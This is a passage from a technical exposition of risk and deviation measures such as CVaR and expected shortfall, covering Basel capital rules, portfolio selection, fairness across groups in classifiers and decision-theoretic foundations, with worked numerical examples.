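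Replacing the quantile with CVaR would make the excess a true deviation measure. For the loan with a PD of 1 per cent, the IRB model would average the stressed losses over the worst 0.1 per cent of economies instead of using the loss at the threshold. The stressed PD would rise from 14.0 to about 17.5 per cent, and capital before the maturity adjustment from 5.86 to about 7.4 per cent. Lowering the confidence level to about 99.7 per cent would restore the original capital. When losses rise and fall together, the CVaR of the total equals the sum of the individual CVaRs, as it does for quantiles, so within this model the switch would be mostly a matter of calibration. It would matter far more for a bank with a few large loans, a case the model leaves out.

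### Expected shortfall for market risk

The Basel Committee has already replaced the quantile with expected shortfall (CVaR) for losses from changing market prices. *Internal models approach* requires banks to calculate it at a level of 97.5 per cent over a basic horizon of ten days, with longer horizons for assets that are harder to sell. Banks must calibrate the calculation to the worst twelve-month period for their portfolio in data going back at least to 2007.

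If losses are normally distributed, expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent is the mean plus 2.34 standard deviations. This is almost the same as the 99 per cent quantile, which is the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations. The two differ more when the loss distribution has a heavier tail.

Banks receive only partial credit for diversification, even though expected shortfall is subadditive. The capital requirement is half the expected shortfall of the whole portfolio plus half the sum of the separate expected shortfalls for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. If a portfolio is exposed to only two of these classes, with an expected shortfall of 60 each and 80 overall, the bank needs 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 120 = 100.

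One part of the market-risk rules also still uses the quantile. For the risk that the issuer of a traded bond or share defaults, banks use value-at-risk at 99.9 per cent over a year. The Committee concedes that nobody can directly check such a model against past results, since the event it describes should happen once in a thousand years.

### Absolute and relative value-at-risk

The market-risk requirement is the expected shortfall without a deduction for the mean, whereas the credit formula deducts the expected loss. Practitioners make the same distinction for quantiles. Absolute value-at-risk measures the loss from zero, and relative value-at-risk measures it from the mean. For the corporate loan, the absolute figure is 6.31 per cent and the relative figure is 5.86 per cent.

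Early drafts of Basel II required capital for the absolute figure, less any provisions the bank had made. The Basel Committee changed to the relative figure in the final version.

For an investment with an expected gain, relative value-at-risk is larger than absolute value-at-risk. If a portfolio has an expected gain of 8 a year and a standard deviation of 15, and its daily returns are independent and normally distributed, its relative value-at-risk over a year at 99 per cent is 34.9. The absolute figure is 26.9, because it subtracts the expected gain. Over ten trading days, the two figures are 7.0 and 6.7. As the horizon shortens, the mean shrinks in proportion to time but the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of time, so the choice of measure matters much less on a trading desk than in a loan department.

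### Paying for the mean

Capital equal to D(X) is adequate only if something else covers E[X]. The Committee's 2005 note says that, under its formula, a bank stays solvent with the intended probability "if EL is covered by provisions or revenues", where EL is the expected loss. Provisions and capital then add up to R(X), the amount that makes the position acceptable.

The current chapter on expected losses in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* requires a bank to compare its total expected loss with its total provisions and deduct any shortfall in provisions from its capital. If a bank has lent 1 billion on the terms of the example, its expected loss is 4.5 million. If its provisions are 3 million, it must deduct 1.5 million. If provisions exceed the expected loss, the bank may be able to count the difference as Tier 2 capital, a weaker kind, but its supervisor must first consider whether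 the estimate of expected loss reflects current conditions.

This check matters more for riskier loans. Suppose a bank holds the required capital but has neither provisions nor income to absorb the expected loss. Under the Committee's model, before the maturity adjustment, its chance of failing within a year rises from the intended 0.1 per cent to about 0.14 per cent if the loans have a PD of 1 per cent. At a PD of 10 per cent, the chance rises to about 0.9 per cent, because the quantile loss is 18.6 per cent of the exposure and capital covers only 14.1, leaving out the expected loss of 4.5.

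## Minimising deviation or minimising risk

Suppose a homeowner faces H, a flood loss of 10 with probability 0.1, and an insurer offers full cover for 6. Buying the cover replaces H with S, a sure loss of 6. An owner who minimises deviation will buy it under any deviation measure, because S has zero deviation and H does not. The owner would buy even at a price of 600, although the flood cannot cost more than 10.

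An owner who minimises CVaR at level 0.8 keeps the hazard H, because its risk is 5 and the risk of the cover is 6. At level 0.9 the risk of H is 10, so the owner buys the cover. The cover costs 5 more than the expected damage, so buying it lowers the risk only if the deviation of H is above 5. The CVaR deviation of H is 4 at level 0.8 and 9 at level 0.9.

### When the mean makes no difference

If all the options have the same mean m, then R(X) = D(X) + m for each of them. For any two options X and Y, it follows that

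R(X) ≤ R(Y) exactly when D(X) ≤ D(Y)

so minimising D and minimising R give the same answer. This holds for every matching pair, coherent or not. The trouble with free lottery tickets can't arise here either. If X never exceeds Y and the two have the same mean, they are equal with probability one, so no option is better than another in every outcome. Someone who compares only options with equal means can use the standard deviation without ever ranking a better prospect as worse.

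Means are equal when, for example, a firm chooses between hedges that each cost their expected value. A decision maker can also make them equal by requiring an exact mean. If the homeowner only requires a mean loss of at most 6, both H and S qualify, and the two objectives can again lead to different choices.

Han and colleagues use R = D + E to rewrite any objective that depends on the mean and the risk as one that depends on the mean and the deviation. Minimising deviation alone is flawed because D(X) = R(X) − E[X], so for a given risk, a higher expected loss makes the deviation smaller. For instance, H and a sure loss of 5 have the same CVaR at level 0.8, but minimising the deviation selects the sure loss, even though its mean is five times as large.

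### A price for dispersion

A compromise is to minimise

E[X] + λD(X)

where λ ≥ 0 is the price of dispersion, meaning the extra expected loss that the user will accept to remove one unit of deviation. At λ = 0 only the mean counts, at λ = 1 the sum is R(X), and as λ grows the choice approaches that of someone who minimises deviation alone.

With the CVaR deviation at level 0.8, the hazard scores 1 + 4λ, which is also the most the owner would pay for full cover. A price of 6 is worth paying only if λ is above 1.25, but E[X] + λD(X) is monotone only for λ up to 1.

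An option is efficient if no other option has a mean and a deviation that are both at least as low, with one of them strictly lower. The efficient options form the efficient frontier. Suppose the insurer also sells cover for half the damage at 3.5. The owner then has an expected loss of 0.5 + 3.5 = 4 and a deviation of 2:

| Choice | Mean | CVaR deviation at 0.8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 1 | 4 | 1 + 4λ |
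| Half cover at 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 + 2λ |
| Full cover at 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

All three choices are efficient, but half cover never has the lowest score, because it beats no cover only if λ is above 1.5 and full cover only if λ is below 1. An owner who instead minimises the mean subject to a deviation of at most 2 will choose half cover. If half cover cost 2.5, its score would be 3 + 2λ, the lowest of the three for λ between 1 and 1.5.

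When the owner can buy any fraction of the cover at a proportionate price, or an investor can mix assets freely, the frontier has no such dents. Every point on it, except possibly at the ends, then minimises the weighted sum for some λ, which is the rate at which mean trades for deviation along the frontier.

Investors often use a ratio instead of choosing λ. If X is the loss from an investment relative to leaving the money in a riskless asset, the expected gain is −E[X], and the ratio is

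−E[X] / D(X)

When D is standard deviation, the ratio of gain to deviation is the Sharpe ratio. If D is positively homogeneous, doubling an investment doubles both its gain and its deviation, so ranking investments by this ratio does not depend on their size.

The Sharpe ratio, like the mean plus standard deviation, can get worse when a position improves. An insurer who sells the cover for 6 holds the position H − 6, which has an expected gain of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so the ratio is 1.67. Adding a free ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1, only in states without a flood, raises the expected gain to 6 but also raises the standard deviation to 4.47, so the ratio falls to 1.34. If the CVaR deviation at 0.9 replaces the standard deviation, the ticket raises the ratio from 0.56 to 0.60.

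A monotone R does not always prevent the fault. With the CVaR deviation at 0.8, the ticket lowers the ratio from 1.25 to 1.20. This happens because the ratio equals gain / (gain + R). A better prospect can't lower this fraction while R is positive, but a larger gain can lower it once R is negative, which is when the ratio is above 1.

### What carries over from Markowitz

Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2004), in *Optimality Conditions in Portfolio Analysis with Generalized Deviation Measures*, study an investor who can hold a riskless asset and several risky ones. The investor minimises D subject to an expected gain of at least Δ over the riskless return. They allow short sales, in which the investor sells borrowed assets. A best portfolio exists if D is closed and some permitted portfolio has a finite deviation.

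If a set of risky holdings is best for a target Δ, doubling every holding is best for 2Δ. Investors who use the same D and the same estimates can therefore share one mix of risky assets, called a master fund, and differ only in how much of it they hold. This extends the one-fund result from Markowitz's approach to any deviation measure.

Textbooks usually assume that the investor puts a positive total amount into the master fund's risky assets, but that depends on the riskless rate. Suppose two uncorrelated assets have equal standard deviations and expected returns of 3 and 5 per cent. The best holdings under standard deviation are then proportional to the expected returns minus the riskless rate:

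| Riskless rate | Holdings in proportion | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | −0.5 and 1.5 | 1 |
| 4% | −1 and 1 | 0 |
| 4.5% | −1.5 and 0.5 | −1 |

At 4.5 per cent the investor sells more risky assets than he buys and puts the proceeds into the riskless asset. Rockafellar and colleagues accordingly distinguish master funds of positive, threshold and negative type.

The condition for a best portfolio comes from comparing small changes. Let X be the portfolio's loss relative to the riskless return, Xᵢ that of asset i, and Q the least favourable weights for X in the risk envelope. If Q is unique, buying a little more of asset i changes the deviation at the rate E[XᵢQ] − E[Xᵢ]. This rate, divided by the asset's expected gain, must be the same for all assets. Otherwise the investor could exchange one asset for another and lower the deviation without lowering the expected gain. The condition becomes

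−E[Xᵢ] = βᵢ × (−E[X]), where βᵢ = (E[XᵢQ] − E[Xᵢ]) / D(X)

For standard deviation, βᵢ is the covariance of Xᵢ with X divided by the variance of X, which is the "beta" of the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), a standard theory of expected returns. For CVaR deviation without ties at the quantile, βᵢ depends on how asset i does when the fund does badly. Suppose that in the fund's worst twentieth of years, the fund's loss averages 20 points above its mean, and a share's loss averages 30 points above its own mean. The share then has a beta of 30/20, or 1.5. If the fund's expected gain over the riskless rate is 4 per cent, the share's must be 6 per cent.

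An investor can use such equations to check whether a portfolio is the best one for the chosen D, but using them to predict returns is harder to justify when D is not standard deviation. The classical argument for prediction assumes that all investors minimise standard deviation, so that their common fund is the market itself. Rockafellar and colleagues point out that the investors who use some other D may be a small group with little influence on prices. The betas may also not be unique. With CVaR and a finite list of scenarios, the quantile itself usually has positive probability, and several choices of Q can then be equally unfavourable.

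### A risk that falls without limit

An efficient portfolio is less certain to exist when investors minimise a risk measure than when they minimise a deviation measure. In *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, Herdegen and Khan (2020) studied investors who weigh expected return against a positively homogeneous risk measure ρ. They call it ρ-arbitrage when a market has no efficient portfolio, because for every portfolio there is another with a higher expected return and no more risk, or with less risk and no lower expected return.

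For example, suppose the insurer can sell any number of policies on the same flood for 6 each. Each policy adds 5 to the expected gain and CVaR(H) − 6 to the risk.

| CVaR level | Risk per policy | Lowest risk with an expected gain of at least 500 | Highest expected gain with a risk of at most 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 | no solution | no solution |
| 5/6 | 0 | any number from 100 up | no solution |
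| 0.9 | 4 | 100 policies | 100 policies |

At level 0.8, a million policies have a risk of −1 million, even though a flood would cost the insurer 4 million, so the limit on risk never restricts how many policies the insurer sells. Minimising the CVaR deviation at the same level, with the same target of 500, gives 100 policies. The deviation can't be negative and rises by 4 with each policy, so it is smallest when the insurer sells only enough policies to meet the target.

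In general, whether efficient portfolios exist depends on the lowest risk per unit of expected gain. If a lowest-risk portfolio exists for a given gain, efficient portfolios exist exactly when its risk is positive, or equivalently when its ratio of gain to deviation is below 1. Rockafellar and colleagues had noticed the problem in an early working paper and, as Herdegen and Khan note, called it an "acceptably free lunch".

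Herdegen and Khan also give a price-based test for CVaR. It uses fair probabilities, under which every asset has the same expected return as the riskless one. At a price of 6, the fair probability of the flood is 0.6, six times the true 0.1, so its weight is 6. ρ-arbitrage is absent exactly when some set of fair probabilities gives every possible outcome a positive probability and keeps all weights below some bound smaller than the cap in the CVaR envelope. That cap is 5 at level 0.8, which is too low for the flood's weight, and 10 at level 0.9, which is high enough.

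For normally distributed returns, the problem arises when the highest available Sharpe ratio is at least the CVaR of a standard normal variable, which is 2.34 at the 97.5 per cent level that Basel uses for market risk. Herdegen and Khan's example has a ratio of 2.5, so CVaR avoids the problem only at levels above about 98.4 per cent. But the Basel horizon is ten days, and with independent returns a ratio of 2.34 over ten days corresponds to about 11.7 over a year, far more than ordinary portfolios achieve. The danger is greater for positions that earn high returns for bearing the risk of rare losses, or where estimation error makes an asset look much better than it is.

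A higher level doesn't remove the problem in principle. Herdegen and Khan prove that for any such risk measure less conservative than the worst case, there is a market in which the risk still falls without limit, even though the market has no ordinary arbitrage, meaning no free chance of profit without a chance of loss. Like the flood policy, the construction uses a loss whose risk is below its worst case and a price between the two.

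Limits on borrowing or position size restore a solution, but may then determine the answer more than the risk measure does. Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, propose giving up positive homogeneity instead. They require sensitivity to large losses, meaning that if a position can lose money, some multiple of it must have positive risk.

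The log-exponential measure has this property. With its scale s set to 1,000, the insurer's risk is lowest at about 260 policies and becomes positive at about 568. But this measure can be infinite for heavy-tailed losses, so Herdegen and Khan construct Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, a variant of CVaR that is finite whenever the mean is finite and is no more complicated to compute than CVaR.

They considered deviation measures as an alternative but objected that regulators care more about the "overall seriousness of possible losses" than about uncertainty. The example of the homeowner who pays 600 for flood cover supports this objection. Minimising a deviation measure guarantees a solution because it leaves out the expected loss, E[X].

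### The case for leaving the mean out

The best argument for ignoring E[X] is that it is hard to estimate accurately. Suppose a share has a volatility, or annual standard deviation, of 20 per cent and independent returns. Its mean annual return, estimated from ten years of data, then has a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3 percentage points. Using daily prices doesn't reduce this error, because the average growth rate depends only on the first and last price. The volatility, estimated from ten years of monthly data, has a standard error of only about 1.3 points if returns are normal.

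*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an early version of a widely cited study, shows how an optimiser magnifies errors in estimated means. In its example, two assets each have a true mean return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best mix is half of each. If the investor estimates the first mean as 9 per cent, the recommended weights become 635 per cent and −535 per cent. Minimising the variance alone would leave them at 50 per cent each, because the calculation doesn't use the means.

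Errors in volatility can do similar damage. If the investor estimates the first volatility as 21 per cent instead of 20, the minimum-variance weights are −168 and 268 per cent. But such an error is much less likely. With ten years of monthly normal returns, a one-point error in the difference between the two means is about one standard error, while a one-point error in the difference between the volatilities is about four standard errors.

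*Optimal versus naive diversification*, by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (published in 2009), compares 14 portfolio models with the rule of putting an equal share, 1/N, into each of N assets. It uses seven datasets of monthly returns and evaluates each model on later data by its Sharpe ratio, the sure return that an investor would accept in its place, and the amount of trading it requires. No model was consistently better than equal weights.

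DeMiguel and colleagues also used figures typical of American shares to calculate how much data the standard mean-variance method would need to outperform equal weights. It would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, whereas investors typically use five or ten years of data. According to the 2006 draft, errors in estimating the means contribute much more to the poor performance than errors in estimating the covariances.

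The model with the best Sharpe ratios in that draft was a minimum-variance portfolio without short sales, which ignores mean returns. This is weak evidence for minimising deviation, because even that portfolio didn't beat equal weights by a statistically significant margin in any of the datasets.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. They list many attempts since the original study to find a strategy that beats equal weights. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios after trading costs for three of the strategies they tested, each using the previous 120 months for its estimates. Short sales are allowed.

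| Assets | Equal weights | Mean-variance | Minimum variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors and the market | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.184 |
| US industries and the market | 0.221 | 0.065 | 0.214 |
| Country indexes and the world | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.148 |
| Market, size and value portfolios | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.067 |
| Twenty portfolios by size and value, and the market | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.299 |
| The same twenty, with four factor portfolios | 0.194 | 0.422 | −0.334 |

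With hindsight, the best mean-variance portfolio of industries would have had a ratio of 0.547, but the version an investor could have held achieved 0.065. Ignoring the means gave a better result than estimating them in four of the six datasets, but in the last dataset it turned the best of the three ratios into the worst. Gelmini and Uberti found no strategy that beat equal weights everywhere, although in some datasets more strategies beat equal weights than in the original study. They attribute the change to more volatile markets. Longer estimation periods and less frequent trading didn't produce a consistent winner either.

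Han and colleagues compared CVaR with criteria that discount small deviations in a portfolio test. They chose the four largest companies in each of ten sectors at the start of 2014, allowed no short sales, ignored trading costs and estimated everything from the previous 500 trading days. With two years of data, the estimated mean annual return of a share with 20 per cent volatility has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

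Their comparison included a Markowitz portfolio that minimised variance subject to an expected log-return of 10 per cent. It returned 6.77 per cent a year, less than the CVaR portfolio and all five new portfolios. (Its reported volatility is 11.47 per cent, but the reported Sharpe ratio fits 11.97.) Among the new portfolios, volatility fell by more than a third as the criterion put more weight on deviation relative to the mean, while the return stayed between 8.7 and 9.3 per cent. This suggests that the estimated means added little. But every portfolio in the test used them in some way, and the comparison didn't include equal weights or a portfolio that minimised deviation alone, so it doesn't show whether the mean should be left out.

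An investor who disregards estimated means in effect treats all the means as equal. By the equal-mean result, minimising R under that assumption gives the same portfolio as minimising D. The assumption is reasonable for forty large American shares, but not for the homeowner, who knows that the cover costs 6 and the expected damage is 1. It also fails once an investor can hold cash, because the portfolio with the lowest deviation is then all cash. An intermediate approach is to move the estimated means closer together before minimising R. DeMiguel and colleagues tested several such methods, with only modest success.

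### Fairness between groups

The same choice arises in machine learning, where losses need not be monetary. A classifier, such as a program that predicts whether borrowers will repay, may make more errors for some groups than for others. Let X be the average loss of a randomly chosen person's group. Its mean is the average loss over the whole population, which standard training minimises, and its deviation measures how much the average loss varies between groups.

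In *Fairness Risk Measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) proposed that a fair classifier should have similar average losses across groups and connected this idea with the financial theory of risk. Royset credits them with pioneering the approach and reports that they define perfect fairness as equal average losses for all groups. They also propose training the classifier by minimising CVaR across groups.

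Suppose group A makes up 80 per cent of the population and group B 20 per cent. The table shows the error rates of three classifiers, in per cent.

| Classifier | Group A | Group B | Mean | CVaR deviation at 0.8 | CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Second | 7 | 10 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Third | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Minimising the mean selects the first classifier, which has a large gap between the groups. Minimising the deviation selects the third, which has no gap but is worse for everyone. Minimising CVaR selects the second, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points.

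Monotonicity matters here because it rules out rewarding a classifier for harming people. Suppose the error rate is 15 per cent for group A and 5 per cent for group B. The mean is 13 and the standard deviation 4, so their sum is 17. Raising group B's error rate to 15 per cent lowers the sum to 15, although nobody benefits. CVaR at 0.8 is 15 before and after, so it neither rewards nor penalises the change. The mean plus half the CVaR deviation does penalise it, rising from 14 to 15. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) reports that Williamson and Menon proved that every fairness risk measure satisfying certain natural axioms is coherent, which excludes the mean plus standard deviation.

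Dentcheva and Tian extend the approach to classifiers with more than two possible answers and to many overlapping groups. They calculate a risk for each group, then take the average of these risks and add a multiple of their upper semideviation. The multiple is at most 1, which keeps the total coherent. They prefer this penalty to a fixed limit on the gap between groups, and report high accuracy with fairness at least as good as that of other methods.

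They also rewrite the simplest version of the penalty in terms of gaps between pairs of groups. The result is a form of Gini deviation, which measures something slightly different when there are more than two groups. For three groups of equal size with risks of 0, 6 and 12, the upper semideviation in mean is 2 and the Gini deviation is 2.67.

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of penalty. Suppose a classifier makes no errors for young men and old women, but misclassifies 20 per cent of old men and 20 per cent of young women. If the four groups are equally large, men and women both have an error rate of 10 per cent, and so do young and old. The deviation is then zero for both sex and age, even though all the errors fall on half the population. Dentcheva and Tian therefore include combined groups, such as young women.

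Royset suggests applying the risk measure to individual losses when the sensitive characteristic is unknown. Averaging within groups can't raise CVaR, so the CVaR of individual losses is an upper limit on the CVaR of average losses across any groups weighted by size. This approach helps only if individual losses vary in degree. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, CVaR at 0.8 is five times the overall error rate, as long as that rate is below 20 per cent, so minimising it would again select the first classifier in the table.

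Two other recent works use a similar penalty. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) recommends the mean plus upper semideviation for combining risks within each class. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) applies it to the units of a technical system to keep them at similar levels of risk.

Minimising deviation in a portfolio avoids the need to estimate mean returns, which are the least reliable inputs. But in fairness problems the deviation compares group means, and estimates of these are unreliable for small groups. If the true error rate is 10 per cent, an estimate from 50 people has a standard error of 4.2 points, so groups of this size with the same true rate will usually appear unequal. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) addresses this problem with bounds that relate the CVaR across subgroups in the training data to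 its true value.

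## What the criterion assumes about preferences

Choosing by minimising a risk measure R commits a user to preferences between losses. Since R(c) = c for a sure loss c, R(X) is the sure loss that the user considers exactly as bad as X. Economists call it the certainty equivalent of X. The deviation D(X) = R(X) − E[X] is then the risk premium, the most that the user would pay above the expected loss to get rid of X. Under CVaR at level 0.8, the hazard H (a loss of 10 with probability 0.1) has a certainty equivalent of 5 and a risk premium of 4.

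A terrible prospect can still carry a small premium. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, describes a lottery that costs a million dollars with probability 0.99 and otherwise pays one dollar. Its CVaR at level 0.8 is a million dollars. The expected loss accounts for about 990,000 of this, and the premium for about 10,000.

### Wealth and scale

Someone with wealth w who faces a loss X has a net loss of X − w. Cash additivity gives R(X − w) = R(X) − w, so the premium is D(X) at every level of wealth. Positive homogeneity makes the premium proportional to the size of the loss, so insuring 10X is worth ten times as much as insuring X.

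*Constant Risk Aversion, The Dual Theory, and the Gini Inequality Index* (Safra and Segal, 1997) states the two properties as one condition on preferences. Under constant risk aversion, the ranking of two prospects stays the same if we add the same constant to all their outcomes or multiply them all by the same positive number. The axioms for R follow because X ranks equally with the sure loss R(X), so X + c ranks equally with R(X) + c, and λX with λR(X).

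The usual objection is that people become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer. In a paper for a 2013 seminar, Xue gives the example of an even chance of winning or losing $500, which should worry someone with $550 more than someone with a fortune. The table shows the most a person would pay to avoid this bet under three criteria.

| Criterion | Wealth of 550 | Wealth of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
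| CVaR at 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Expected logarithm of wealth | 321 | 12.5 |
| Mean minus dispersion of the logarithm of wealth | 443 | 259 |

CVaR gives both people the same premium, which is hard to defend as a description of anyone's taste.

A bank supervisor can reply that a capital requirement doesn't depend on preferences, because a dollar set aside covers a dollar of loss whether the bank is rich or poor. Constant premiums are also a fair approximation when the sums at stake are small compared with wealth. With logarithmic utility, adding 100 to a wealth of 10,000 lowers the premium for the bet only from 12.51 to 12.38.

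Another reply is that users can choose a milder D as they get richer. This works only up to a point. Let R_w(X) be the certainty equivalent of X for someone with wealth w. A sure loss of c leaves that person with w − c, so

R_w(X + c) = c + R_{w−c}(X)

If premiums fall with wealth, the right-hand side is more than c + R_w(X), so R_w isn't cash additive. Adjusting D from year to year is harmless, but a single D can't be used to compare options that would leave the person rich in some cases and poor in others.

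*Mean-Dispersion Preferences and Constant Absolute Uncertainty Aversion* (Grant and Polak, 2011) measures the dispersion of utility instead of money. It values a prospect at its mean utility minus ρ(d), where d lists how far utility is from its mean in each state and ρ is the premium. This is R = D + E written for gains. The premium stays the same when a constant is added to every utility, but it may change when a constant is added to every sum of money. In the last row of the table, where utility is the logarithm of wealth and ρ is half the mean absolute deviation, the premium in money falls from 443 to 259.

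Chambers, Grant and colleagues later let the premium vary, using preferences that still depend only on mean utility and dispersion, but no longer simply by subtracting one from the other. They find that standard results about how choices respond to wealth and risk still hold, as does a version of the capital asset pricing model. Xue also studies a class of preferences in which aversion to uncertainty can change. When that aversion is constant, these are the variational preferences, which rank choices by their worst expected utility after adding a penalty for each alternative probability.

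### The independence axiom

Expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, gives each outcome a utility and ranks prospects by their average utility. For losses, it is simpler to use a disutility v that rises with the loss and to prefer the prospect with the lower E[v(X)]. The theory rests on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if X and Y are equally bad, a coin flip between X and a third prospect Z must be as bad as a coin flip between Y and Z.

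CVaR at level 0.5 violates the axiom. A sure loss of 1 has a CVaR of 1, and so does an even chance of losing 0 or 1, because the loss of 1 makes up its entire worst half. If a coin toss then cancels the loss on heads, the sure loss becomes a loss of 1 with probability 0.5, and its CVaR is still 1. The even chance becomes a loss of 1 with probability 0.25, which makes up only half of the worst half, so its CVaR falls to 0.5.

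The case for independence is that the coin shouldn't matter. If it lands heads, the earlier choice made no difference, and if it lands tails, the person faces one of two prospects that already seemed equally bad. A defender of CVaR can answer that whether an outcome belongs to the worst half depends on what else could have happened, so nobody can judge one branch without the other. That answer suits a capital rule, which has to cover the whole position at once, but it is weaker for someone who can still act after the coin has landed.

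### Which utilities are cash additive?

Under expected utility, the certainty equivalent is the number R(X) for which v(R(X)) = E[v(X)]. Take a sure loss of x and add a small risk Z with mean zero. The premium for Z is approximately

½ × v″(x)/v′(x) × the variance of Z

Cash additivity requires this premium to be the same at every x, so v″/v′ must equal some constant a. The logarithm of v′ then rises at the steady rate a, which makes v′ proportional to exp(ax). If a is zero, v is linear, and otherwise it is exponential. For a risk-averse person a is positive, and the certainty equivalent is

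R(X) = (1/a) log E[exp(aX)]

With a = 1 this is the log-exponential measure, and subtracting the mean completes the exponential pair:

R(X) = log E[exp(X)]

D(X) = log E[exp(X − E[X])]

For small losses D is close to half the variance. A loss of 0.1 with probability 0.1 has a deviation of 0.00046, and half its variance is 0.00045. (Someone who wants a different v can use it as a regret measure, as in Rockafellar's 2010 slides. Minimising over the sum set aside then gives a cash-additive R for any v, but this R is generally not the certainty equivalent of v.)

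The linear case has no premium and the exponential case isn't positively homogeneous, so no pair that satisfies the 2006 axioms can agree with expected utility.

This has one clear advantage, which is that a person can refuse a small favorable bet and still accept a large, much more favorable one. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing 100 or winning 110, whatever their wealth. An exponential v reproduces that choice only if a is at least about 0.00091. But then exp(800a) is above 2, so the same person turns down an even chance of losing 800 or winning any sum. The mean plus 0.05 times the CVaR deviation at level 0.5 gives the small bet a risk of −5 + 0.05 × 105 = 0.25, so the person refuses it. An even chance of losing 800 or winning 10,000 has a risk of −4,600 + 0.05 × 5,400 = −4,330, so the person accepts it.

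As a bet shrinks, a homogeneous premium shrinks in proportion to its size, while the exponential premium shrinks with the square of its size. Economists call these first-order and second-order risk aversion, and Safra and Segal connect them with constant risk aversion. If an exponential v is curved enough that a person refuses the bet at 100, it implies absurd choices for larger sums. Under the homogeneous rule, anyone who refuses the bet at 100 must also refuse it at one cent, which is odd but seems a much smaller problem.

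### Yaari's dual theory

Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk (1987) replaces independence with an axiom about adding losses. If a person is indifferent between X and Y, they are also indifferent between X + Z and Y + Z, provided that all three losses rise and fall together. The dual theory transforms the probabilities instead of the outcomes, which are what expected utility transforms. It uses a function h that rises from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1, so a loss of w with probability p has the certainty equivalent h(p) × w.

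For CVaR at level α, h(p) is p/(1 − α), capped at 1. At level 0.8, the probability of 0.1 in H therefore counts as 0.5, which again gives 5. At level 0.5, a probability of one half counts as 1, so the even chance of 0 or 1 has the same CVaR as the sure loss of 1.

A weighted average of CVaRs at different levels also belongs to the dual theory, and its h is the same weighted average of their h functions. Every such h is concave, and every concave h comes from such an average if the average may include the worst case. The risk-averse preferences in the dual theory are therefore exactly those that weighted averages of CVaRs represent. For example, if level α gets weight 2(1 − α), the average is the mean plus the Gini deviation, and h(p) = 2p − p².

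The mean plus the standard deviation doesn't belong to this class, because when losses rise and fall together, as the two shares in the reinsurance example do, their standard deviations need not add up to the standard deviation of the total loss.

Economists use the same formulas to measure inequality. Gul and Pesendorfer (2023), in *Lorenz Expected Utility Theory*, generalise a welfare function that multiplies average income by one minus the Gini index. The index is the Gini deviation divided by the mean, so welfare is the mean minus the Gini deviation. If half the population earns 20 and half earns 60, the mean is 40, the Gini deviation is 10 and welfare is 30. Under this criterion, 30 is also the certainty equivalent for someone equally likely to belong to either half. Gul and Pesendorfer apply a more general discount to expected utility instead of income, which lets their theory cover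 both expected utility with distorted probabilities and theories of disappointment.

### Spreads and stochastic dominance

A mean-preserving spread replaces an outcome with a gamble whose mean is that outcome. For example, if a loss of 5 has probability 0.2, replacing the 5 with an even chance of 0 or 10 gives a loss of 10 with probability 0.1, which is H.

A law-invariant deviation measure is never lower for the more spread-out loss H than for the original loss. Suppose there are ten equally likely states, and one version of H costs 10 in the first state while another costs 10 in the second. Half of each version together costs 5 in each of those two states, which is the original loss. Both versions have the same deviation by law invariance, so by convexity the blend can't have a higher one. Without law invariance, the two versions could have different deviations, and the argument would fail.

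Han and colleagues rely on a general result of this kind for continuous, law-invariant measures on an atomless probability space. *Quantile-based Deviation Measures*, by Molyboha, Grechuk and Zabarankin, reports the same result for a class that includes all closed law-invariant deviation measures on such spaces. The inequality need not be strict. For example, at level 0.8, the loss of 5 with probability 0.2 and its spread H both have a CVaR of 5.

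Second-order stochastic dominance also compares losses with different means. X dominates Y if E[u(X)] ≤ E[u(Y)] for every increasing convex disutility u, so no risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility would prefer Y. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, use an equivalent test. Stated for losses, it requires that for every limit C, the expected excess of X over C is no larger than that of Y. They describe this as a problem with a continuum of criteria, which makes it hard to use in computation.

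Dominance leaves many pairs of losses unranked. H has an expected excess of 0.8 over a limit of 2, while a sure loss of 2 has none. Over a limit of 0, H has an expected excess of 1 and the sure loss has 2. Neither dominates the other, so risk-averse people can disagree about which is worse, and the ranking under R depends on the choice of D.

Whenever X dominates Y, we can turn X into Y by first increasing the loss or leaving it unchanged in each outcome, and then spreading it out. A criterion therefore respects dominance if it is monotone and never favours a spread. Under the conditions above, a law-invariant R = D + E respects dominance exactly when D is range dominated. The mean plus the standard deviation never favours a spread, but it doesn't respect dominance, because it ranks a free lottery ticket below having no ticket.

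Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved an early case. In terms of losses, they score each option by its mean plus k times its upper semideviation, in either the average or the root-mean-square form. For k up to 1, if one option dominates another, its score is at least as good. For k strictly between 0 and 1, they also show that another available option can dominate the one with the best score only if the two have the same mean and the same semideviation.

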